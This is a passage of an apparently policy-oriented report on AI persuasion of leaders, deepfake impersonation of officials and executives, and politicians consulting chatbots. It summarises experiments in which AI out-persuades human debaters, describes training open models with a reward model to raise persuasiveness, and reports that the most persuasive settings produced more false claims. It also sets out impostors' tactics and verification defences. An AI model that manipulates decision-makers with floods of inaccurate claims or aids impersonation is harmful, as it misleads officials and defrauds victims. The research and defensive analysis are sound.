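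In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools. GPT-4 wrote some participants a generic argument and others an argument based on their answers at the start of the survey. Both kinds changed attitudes by roughly the same amount. A separate check suggested that the core arguments were also similar, so the experiments mostly tested how GPT-4 presented an argument to each person rather than which argument it chose.

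The experiments could detect differences of more than about 1.5 percentage points, so they rule out a large benefit from personalisation. But the messages moved attitudes by only 2.5 to 4 points on average. If personalisation had increased the effect from 3 points to 4, making the message a third more effective, the researchers might well have missed it.

Inaccurate profiles may partly explain the weak result in practice. Suppose a message that fits the target's personality does 4 points better than a generic one, and one that fits the opposite personality does 4 points worse. A profiler who is right 59% of the time would gain only about 0.7 points on average, compared with 4 points for one who is always right. Inaccurate profiling doesn't explain Argyle and colleagues' result, because their participants supplied the information themselves.

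An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If a particular detail made a message 10 points more effective for one person in ten and made no difference for the rest, the average gain would be one point, too small for these experiments to detect reliably. An intelligence service studying one minister for months might discover that she is one of the people affected. Argyle and colleagues mention that hard-to-obtain information, or repeated contact over time, might produce larger effects than their short surveys did.

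A profile of one person can also guide choices that the experiments didn't test. It might suggest which former colleague she trusts, when she will be under pressure or which decision she cares little about. Who delivers a message could matter more than how it is worded, and a long correspondence would give the sender chances to correct early mistakes.

None of this shows that a heavily researched leader is easy to persuade. Argyle and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who claims another kind of customisation works better should explain why. A leader's long public record may consist mostly of rehearsed statements. In the German phishing experiment, the people with the most public information about them were less likely to click than the others.

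A manipulator can't run a controlled experiment on a single target. He could test messages on similar people or on a simulation of the target, and GoLaxy's documents describe plans to simulate the preferences and language of target audiences. But if the profile behind the simulation is wrong, the simulation will respond well to the wrong message.

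## How well AI persuades in conversation, and whether leaders differ

Large experiments on members of the public give fairly good estimates of how far a conversation with an AI moves someone's stated opinion, and how quickly the effect fades. The estimates are less certain for people in office, who often know more about the question and have to act on their answer.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

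*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the toughest comparison of AI with human persuaders. Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The two exchanged messages for a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about something non-political.

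The human persuaders included 132 ordinary survey workers and the 87 best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

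| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. The AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it, comparing each group with the AI in the same experiment. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.) The debaters improved by 1.0 point, which was small enough to be chance.

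The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The rules may have held the humans back. They had to write every message during the conversation and could not paste in the prepared text that a lobbyist would normally use. They also had to persuade strangers in writing. The experiments did not test AI against people who already had the listener's trust, such as a special adviser who has worked with a minister for years.

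### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Over six replies, the AI wrote roughly 1,800 words and the debater 320. The researchers think throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text, explains most of AI's advantage.

In one test, researchers made an AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take about 1.6 points. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well it had understood them.

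The same relationship appeared among the human persuaders. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants also seemed unable to spot false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

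It is less clear why more claims persuade. Each one may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, many weak claims could impress an official who has no time to examine them. A department that limits briefings to two pages already limits how much a persuader can say. But the researchers both shortened and slowed the AI's replies, so their result does not show how much a page limit alone would achieve.

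*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and found that conversations with AI were more persuasive than campaign videos. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay rose by about 20 percentage points after a conversation with AI and by about 14 after a video. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence made no clear difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13. This doesn't refute the throughput explanation, because telling a model to use facts doesn't establish how many it used. It does mean that a prompt that helps one model may hurt another.

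### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), studied what makes some models more persuasive than others by having 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

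The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. For two models that anyone can download, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It also made the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

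Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system without using a large AI company's service or facing its safeguards. But the method might not work as well on leaders, because the reward model was trained on conversations with members of the public, and a manipulator is very unlikely to have tens of thousands of recorded conversations with ministers.

Models were also more persuasive when researchers told them to use facts and evidence, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Personalisation added less than half a point. Conversation made a larger difference, as it was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. This comparison resembles the difference between a minister reading a briefing paper and questioning a chatbot about it.

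The most persuasive settings were often the least accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a lobbyist who picks the most persuasive tool could send officials more false figures without intending to deceive anyone.

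Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far a persuader could shift people's views by combining the best model, prompt and training. They predicted a shift of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

### Voters, and how long the effect lasts

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, which is more than a typical political advertisement achieves. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts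 proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, support moved by more than ten points, presumably because fewer people had firm views.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In an earlier experiment, described in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. They found no difference in its effect. A notice that an adviser is an AI may therefore do very little to protect a minister. Smith and colleagues tested warnings that named the AI's tactics and hidden incentives, and those did help.

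Several teams asked participants for their opinions again later:

| Conversation | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| College fees for immigrants, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Harris or Trump | 41 days | About 34% |
| Ten British policy proposals, with several 2025 and 2026 models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

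In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Fading matters a great deal to a campaign that talks to voters in January about a November election, but much less to someone trying to influence a minister who will sign a decision on Friday. The effect on her only has to last until she signs. An AI that she consults every day could repeat its case before the effect wears off, but these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make people tired of the argument.

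Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They thought chatbots posed little threat to elections at the time because ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up. But a manipulator targeting one minister doesn't need to reach many people, so this limit gives the minister little protection.

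### How officials respond to evidence

All these experiments recruited ordinary adults, mostly through online survey panels, and none set out to recruit ministers, legislators or executives. One clue about better-informed people comes from the 2026 comparison with experts, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

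This is weak evidence that knowledge gives some protection. The figures measure AI's lead over humans, not its total effect, so they do not establish how far well-informed people moved. A knowledgeable member of a survey panel may also know far less about media ownership than a case officer at Ofcom, although a culture secretary in her first week might know no more than the panel member.

Experiments on real officials have mostly tested how they respond to research findings rather than to AI. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after learning the results. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

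In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers, practitioners and researchers in international development changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that indicate how precise an estimate is. The policymakers began with higher expectations of development programmes than the other two groups and felt more certain of those expectations, although they said they knew the programmes less well.

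A small calculation shows why ignoring precision is a problem. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 points, and her uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 3 points. A study then reports a rise of 10. If she follows Bayes' rule and both uncertainties have a bell-curve shape, the weight she should give the study is:

weight = 3² / (3² + standard error²)

An official should give a precise study, with a standard error of 1, a weight of 0.9, which moves her estimate to 9.2. She should give an imprecise one, with a standard error of 6, a weight of only 0.2, which moves it to 3.6. If she ignores precision and goes halfway in both cases, she ends at 6, which is too low for the precise study and too high for the imprecise one. An AI that can quickly find a dozen small studies with encouraging results could therefore mislead her without inventing anything.

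Evidence does not always persuade politicians, though. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, who tended to interpret information in line with their existing attitudes. More evidence strengthened this tendency, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

That is nearly the opposite of the result in the AI experiments, where more claims meant more persuasion. One possible reason is that politicians defend their positions harder than other people do. Another is that the Danish politicians read fixed information, whereas a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. Researchers would have to test a chatbot on politicians to learn which explanation is right.

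Experience in office does not seem to remove ordinary errors of judgement. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to sitting politicians and other citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely than the other citizens to persist with a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to choose an option when the researchers presented it as the status quo. The framing of a choice also strongly affected which risks the politicians would take. Officials can watch for this in their briefings, for example by checking whether an option labelled "existing policy" really is the existing policy.

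### From a survey answer to an official act

The effect of a 13-point shift on an agreement scale depends on where a minister starts, so it can't be read as a 13-percentage-point rise in her chance of approving a merger. Suppose she approves only if her support exceeds 50. The shift would reverse her decision if she started at 45 but not if she started at 20. Among many ministers with starting points spread evenly from 0 to 100, it would reverse about 13 decisions in 100, all by ministers who started between 37 and 50. That proportion is close to the shift of 0.10 in the earlier merger calculation. It would be lower if most ministers had settled views near the ends of the scale.

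The things that change people's opinions can also differ from those that change their actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI talked to them about one of eight real petitions, which they could then sign with their own name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

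In the first experiment, which used 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the combinations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, but with so few combinations the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. Similarly, in the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

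The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but it mainly got signatures from people who already supported it. Lobbyists do something similar when they concentrate on legislators who agree with them. An AI could persuade a sympathetic legislator to propose an amendment she would otherwise never have got round to, and surveys of her opinions before and after would find no change.

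But signing a petition takes a minute and commits the signer to very little, whereas a minister who approves a merger has to give reasons, satisfy legal tests and defend the result in Parliament. The second Brazilian experiment provides better evidence about official acts. Hjort and colleagues told mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, which raised the probability that their municipality adopted the policy by 10 percentage points. The policy was simple and the research was genuine, so the mayors had good reason to act on it. A false or one-sided case for a controversial policy would probably meet more resistance.

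Researchers could test AI on officials more directly. Sitting politicians took part in the Danish study and the three-country one, so recruitment is possible. Volunteers from a ministry or regulator could each question an AI about an invented merger and then write a formal recommendation. Some would use a neutral AI, and others would use one instructed to favour the bidder. The researchers would compare the recommendations, and could also have a second official review each one to see how often ordinary checking corrects the bias.

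## Impersonating officials and executives

An AI can change a minister's mind only if she reads or listens to it. An impostor can get her attention by posing as someone she would answer, and may also gain some of the trust she has in that person. Impersonation is old, but AI has made it cheap to copy a voice or a face, and public figures have left many hours of recordings to copy from.

### The stages of an impersonation

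In most impersonations, the impostor poses as someone the target would respond to and makes contact through a channel that person might plausibly use. The impostor then gives a reason for haste or secrecy and asks for information, money, a statement or access to an account.

A case that Singapore's police made public in May 2026 had all of these stages. The scammers sent a man a WhatsApp message with a photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the secretary to the cabinet, and told him to attend a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. According to The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong*, they also sent an email in the secretary's name asking for urgent funds because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. They promised repayment within 15 business days in a letter with the prime minister's apparent signature. The victim signed a non-disclosure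 agreement before joining the video call.

CNA's *Police obtain footage of fake Zoom meeting in scam impersonating PM Wong* describes a meeting that appeared to include Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment firm BlackRock. Several of the supposed officials gave briefings, and the fake prime minister ended by acknowledging the victim's attendance. A scammer posing as a lawyer then handled the payment. The victim transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) before he became suspicious and contacted the real secretary to the cabinet.

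The police concluded that the scammers had added false speech to pre-recorded videos and broadcast everything through one account. The fake prime minister therefore never had to hold a conversation. Few guests would interrupt a prime minister with an unexpected question, which might have exposed him.

### Why rank helps the impostor

A stranger on the telephone can get people to comply by claiming authority. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger who called himself a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were ready to give it before an observer stopped them. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to obey.

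The second experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much the colleagues helped. But it suggests why impostors ask for secrecy, since a target who has promised not to discuss a request can't ask a colleague whether it seems odd.

Rank also makes unusual requests believable. A chief executive may really be planning a confidential acquisition, and a junior accountant has probably never heard how he talks about one. She may not have his direct number and may worry that checking will annoy him. Employees may also skip their normal checks when they think they are speaking to law enforcement, according to Pete Luban, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership*.

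A senior official's name puts a different kind of pressure on peers than on subordinates. A foreign minister does not take orders from the US secretary of state, but she could cause offence by ignoring a message from him, so she has good reason to reply even to an unfamiliar account.

### Thefts from companies and wealthy individuals

The best-known corporate case happened in Hong Kong in early 2024. A finance employee at Arup, a British engineering firm, was suspicious of an email about a secret transaction but was reassured by a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) puts the loss at over $25 million. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office, and Arup later confirmed that it was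 the victim.

In February 2025, callers using what sounded like the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, asked some of the country's richest business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. They said the Bank of Italy would repay them. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced to the Netherlands and froze. Crosetto made the fraud public after one of the targets contacted him.

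American prosecutors announced a much larger case on 5 November 2026, alleging that three men and their associates stole about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. According to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies, often starting with an email to the accounting department about a confidential deal. The group then called, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes his face.

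The fake chief executive then sent the employee to a fake lawyer, who said where to wire the money. Help Net Security reports that one defendant kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's part, including lines meant to stop victims from talking to their colleagues. The largest listed loss was $11.6 million, by a British financial technology company. These are allegations, and no court has yet tried the men.

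The frequency of such attempts is hard to measure. In a Gartner survey cited by Help Net Security, 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one incident in the past year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on a video call. The officers could count only the incidents they knew about, and they may sometimes have mistaken an ordinary impostor for a deepfake.

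The FBI received 32,424 complaints about people impersonating US government officials in 2025, up from 17,367 in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Reports Surge in Government Impersonation Scams, $798M in Losses* (2026). These complaints come from the public at large, and many of the impostors may not have used AI.

These frauds show that a false voice or face can get an experienced person to authorise a large payment. The thieves all wanted money and had no interest in changing a law or policy.

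### Impostors who contacted officials

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and invited one by text to talk on Signal.

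According to the cable, the impostor used AI-generated text and voice, and probably wanted access to information or accounts. An unnamed official quoted in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) said the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated". If the cable is right about the aim, the impostor was trying to steal information rather than influence policy, although stolen messages could help someone influence policy later.

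A few weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that senators, governors and business executives were receiving texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. Some people heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated, but the calls did not come from her number. FBI officials told the White House they did not think a foreign nation was involved.

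Mediaite's *Someone Is Reportedly Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff in Texts* quotes the Journal on what gave the impostor away. The messages were more formal than Wiles's own and often ungrammatical, and they included questions about Trump that she should have been able to answer herself. One asked for a cash transfer. The Journal also reported that one lawmaker was asked for a list of people the president might pardon. That request was closer to official business, but the report did not establish how the impostor meant to use the list.

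Someone impersonated Wiles again in August 2026, this time in messages to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. A government official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Burnham soon grew suspicious and reported the exchange, and that the messages had "no significance". Burnham said there had been "zero consequence" (Nerozzi, 2026, *Burnham*). Both the official and Burnham had reason to play the incident down, and nobody has published the messages.

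NDTV's *UK PM Exchanged Messages With Someone Posing As Trump Ally*, citing Politico, says the British embassy raised the matter with the White House because the British government feared someone had hacked Wiles's phone again. A White House official denied that the phone had been hacked again. The same article says there were no phone calls, so the impostor did not need a cloned voice and may not have used AI at all.

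Reports differ on when the messages began. A person briefed on the matter told Politico that the two exchanged a few messages after Burnham took office, while ThePrint's *Andy Burnham was texting a fake Trump chief of staff* (2026) says they started before he became prime minister. If ThePrint is right, the impostor reached him before he had a prime minister's staff and security, and the contact continued after he took office.

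Some callers have seemed more interested in policy. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked Cardin about the coming American election and pressed him to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin thought the questions were out of character and ended the call. The State Department then confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba, and the Senate's security office warned other offices.

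The caller's aim remains unproven. He may have wanted a recording to publish, or to learn what an influential senator thought. Neither would directly change American policy, but a clip of a senator supporting strikes on Russia could embarrass him and strain relations between governments.

In September 2023 a Russian comedian posing as an African politician telephoned Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, who told him there was "a lot of fatigue" about the war in Ukraine. Her diplomatic adviser resigned after the comedian and his partner published a recording of the call. The hoaxers used an actor's voice and an appointment with her office, not a deepfake.

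In 2024, David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, had a video call with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine (*Embarrassing breach as Burnham exchanges texts*, The Irish Times, 2026). The Foreign Office announced the hoax itself, partly in case someone released edited footage. The announcement gave viewers a reason to distrust any clip before it appeared.

There is no public evidence that an impostor changed a vote or a policy in any of these cases. One reason may be that official decisions usually take long enough for people to check with each other. Suppose someone posing as the head of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told the culture secretary that the regulator had dropped its objections to a newspaper merger. Her officials would be expecting a written report, and they would discover the lie when it arrived. A bank transfer is easier to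 exploit because one employee can complete it within the hour. Some official acts, such as a military order or a statement during a crisis, are just as quick, and an impostor who prompted one could do much more harm.

### Why detection software is not enough

Canada's Competition Bureau (2026) still advises people to look and listen for flaws, such as faces that don't blink and flat or choppy voices. Singapore's police noticed such a flaw in the speakers, whose lips did not match their words. But the police were studying a recording they already knew to be false, while the victim was taking part in what he thought was a meeting with his prime minister.

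The flaws in fakes are also disappearing. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, said in Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (July 2025) that fakes had become much harder for people to spot and that their makers were "getting the upper hand" over the people who build detectors. The tools for making fakes have improved since then.

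Software may do better than the eye, but it runs into a problem of arithmetic because false calls are rare. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is false, and a detector catches 95% of the false calls and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. In 100,000 calls, the results would be:

| | Detector raises an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
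| All calls | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

About 1.9% of the alerts (95 of 5,090) would be real. A private office that takes 40 calls a day would average two false alarms a day and one fake call every 25 days. Its staff would probably soon start ignoring the alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine calls.

The same detector is more useful on calls that already seem suspicious. If one in five of those calls is fake, about 83% of the alerts will be correct. An office could use the software as a second opinion when a caller asks for something unusual, but about 1 in 77 of the suspicious calls it doesn't flag would be fake.

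These figures also assume that the detector stays accurate, but an attacker can test a fake on commercial detectors before using it. Chandra and colleagues found in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) that freely available detectors did much worse on fakes that had circulated online in 2024 than on older test collections.

The office needs to know whether the caller is who he claims to be, and even a perfect detector of AI-generated speech can't establish that. It would not have flagged the comedian who called Meloni, and it can't identify who is using a phone to send texts. It might also flag a real minister who was speaking through translation software.

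### Checking who is asking

Four procedures address that question more directly. Each has a cost, and each tends to fail in a particular way.

| Procedure | How it works | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band verification | Staff confirm the request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply | A few minutes, and sometimes an awkward call to a superior | Staff use the contact details in the message, or check only after acting |
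| Code words | The caller gives a word that both sides agreed beforehand | Choosing, remembering and changing the words | People forget the word, feel rude asking for it, or store it where an intruder can read it |
| Authenticated accounts | Official business takes place only on accounts whose owners the organisation has verified | Managing devices, and giving up the convenience of personal apps | Someone takes over a genuine account, or a leader switches to an unofficial one |
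| Two-person approval | A second person must agree before money moves or an order takes effect | Delay, and someone on duty out of hours | The second person relies on the first and checks nothing |

Out-of-band verification, or checking a request through a separate channel, is probably the most useful defence because it works whether the impostor uses AI, an actor or a plain text message. The Cyprus Mail reports that police in Cyprus, supporting an Interpol campaign, advised people to end a suspicious call and contact the supposed caller on a number they already trust. The separate channel matters because impostors can answer any number or address they supplied.

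Timing matters as much. The victim in Singapore and the employee at Arup both contacted the right people, but only after sending the money.

Calling back on a known number can also fail if an intruder controls the real phone, as British officials feared in the Wiles case. For a serious request, an office should also contact a second person, such as the supposed caller's private secretary. Aides can do this without involving the minister. The check is less insulting if a rule requires it for every unusual request, including the minister's own. The rule also protects junior officials, who would otherwise have to decide whether a prime minister sounds genuine.

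Code words suit small groups who know each other, such as a chief executive and the finance team. A question about a shared memory can serve the same purpose without preparation. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received a call about a confidential deal from someone imitating the voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Such questions work only if the answer is private, and an intruder who had read the two men's messages might have known it. They are also of little use to a new prime minister who has never met the person writing to him.

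The Rubio impostor used the Signal display name "marco.rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official email address. Signal users can choose any display name, so the name does not prove who is writing. The app's encryption stops outsiders from reading a message but does not confirm who opened the account. Officials can check each other's identity by comparing security codes in person or keeping a verified directory of each other's numbers.

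A verified account is only as safe as the process for recovering it when its owner loses a phone or password. An Indian government unit warned in June 2026 that fraudsters may use facial recordings from deceptive video calls or fake job interviews to get past face checks and account recovery, according to Prokerala's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). An organisation could require senior staff to recover accounts in person, though this is slow and inconvenient for anyone who is travelling.

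Two-person approval stopped one of the payments in the American indictment. In October 2024 impostors deceived an employee of a New York investment bank into authorising a transfer of about $2.8 million, but the bank's back office stopped it before the money left, according to International Business Times UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs*. The second person should confirm the request independently, because a second signature adds almost no protection if both people attend the same fake video call. The impostors in the Singapore and American cases used non-disclosure agreements to keep that second person out, so an organisation should make clear that no promise of secrecy, even to the chief executive, overrides the need for a second approval.

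Requiring a second signature can stop a fraudulent payment, but it can't take back what a minister has told an impersonator on a call. Until her staff have confirmed who is calling, she should say only what she would be willing to see published.

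## AI advisers in the offices of leaders

An AI adviser is any AI system that leaders or their staff consult for facts, options or recommendations. In most known cases it is an ordinary commercial chatbot. Leaders and their staff choose to consult these systems, whereas an impostor has to get past the staff. Some politicians have talked openly about using one, and journalists have uncovered other cases. We know a fair amount about what leaders asked, but very little about whether the answers changed their decisions.

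### Trump's questions to Grok

During a private Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), published in TIME magazine, describes the session, and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. Trump, who was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time, asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall.

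American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, but this doesn't show that the answer caused the operation. The account of what Grok said comes from one unnamed official. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat* notes that TIME did not report any recommendation from Grok to capture him. The administration was already preparing a naval blockade and planning for what would follow Maduro's possible removal, according to Adevărul's *Trump s-a consultat cu Grok înainte de capturarea lui Maduro*. Trump may have asked because he already favoured the operation. Two senior House Democrats have since asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots, but The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* says no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation.

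Celebrations did break out after the capture, and officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. But some people were almost certain to celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler, so an unreliable chatbot would probably have made the same forecast as a reliable one. Asking how the Venezuelan army would respond, or who would govern a year later, would have tested Grok better. Leaders seldom choose their questions to test a chatbot, and an easy success may make them trust its next answer too much.

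### What other leaders have disclosed

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has publicly cited a chatbot to defend himself. Critics said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine the bodies' independence. Lee replied on X that he had checked with Google's Gemini, and his reply caused an outcry, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis.

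In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot, Le Chat, for a "second opinion". Euronews reports that he would ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the exact opposite. His spokesman said that security-sensitive information did not go into the chatbots.

Even a general question can be revealing. A prime minister who asks a chatbot for the best case against his own policy may be expressing a doubt he has shared with nobody else. Someone with access to the chatbot's logs might learn more about him from a month of such questions than from years of rehearsed speeches.

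A freedom-of-information request in 2025 obtained questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. The answer to the first question could influence policy, because a minister who reads a list of causes may consider only remedies for those causes, even if he never quotes the list.

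Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took office in September 2025. According to the reply to a later request, reported by Tech.eu, neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business since then. Narayan does use ChatGPT personally for "core research" and background information, which may be hard to separate from official business because his job is AI policy. A government spokesperson added that AI tools supported the work the two ministers direct. The government says one of its tools, Consult, sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. Ministers who don't use chatbots may therefore still depend on an AI's account of what the public thinks.

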